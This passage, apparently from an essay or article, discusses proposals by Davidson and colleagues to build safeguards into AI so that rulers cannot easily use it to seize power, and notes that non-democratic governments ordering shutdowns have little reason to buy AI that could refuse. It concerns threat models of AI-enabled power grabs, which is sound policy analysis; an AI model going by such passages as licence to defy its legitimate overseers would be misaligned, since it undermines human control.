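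A ruler could also remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that this would be harder once contracts, courts and rival companies supported the safeguards, and that some leaders might never try to seize power unless they saw an easy opportunity. Their proposals are for democracies, though, and a government that already orders shutdowns at will has little reason to buy AI that could refuse to carry them out.
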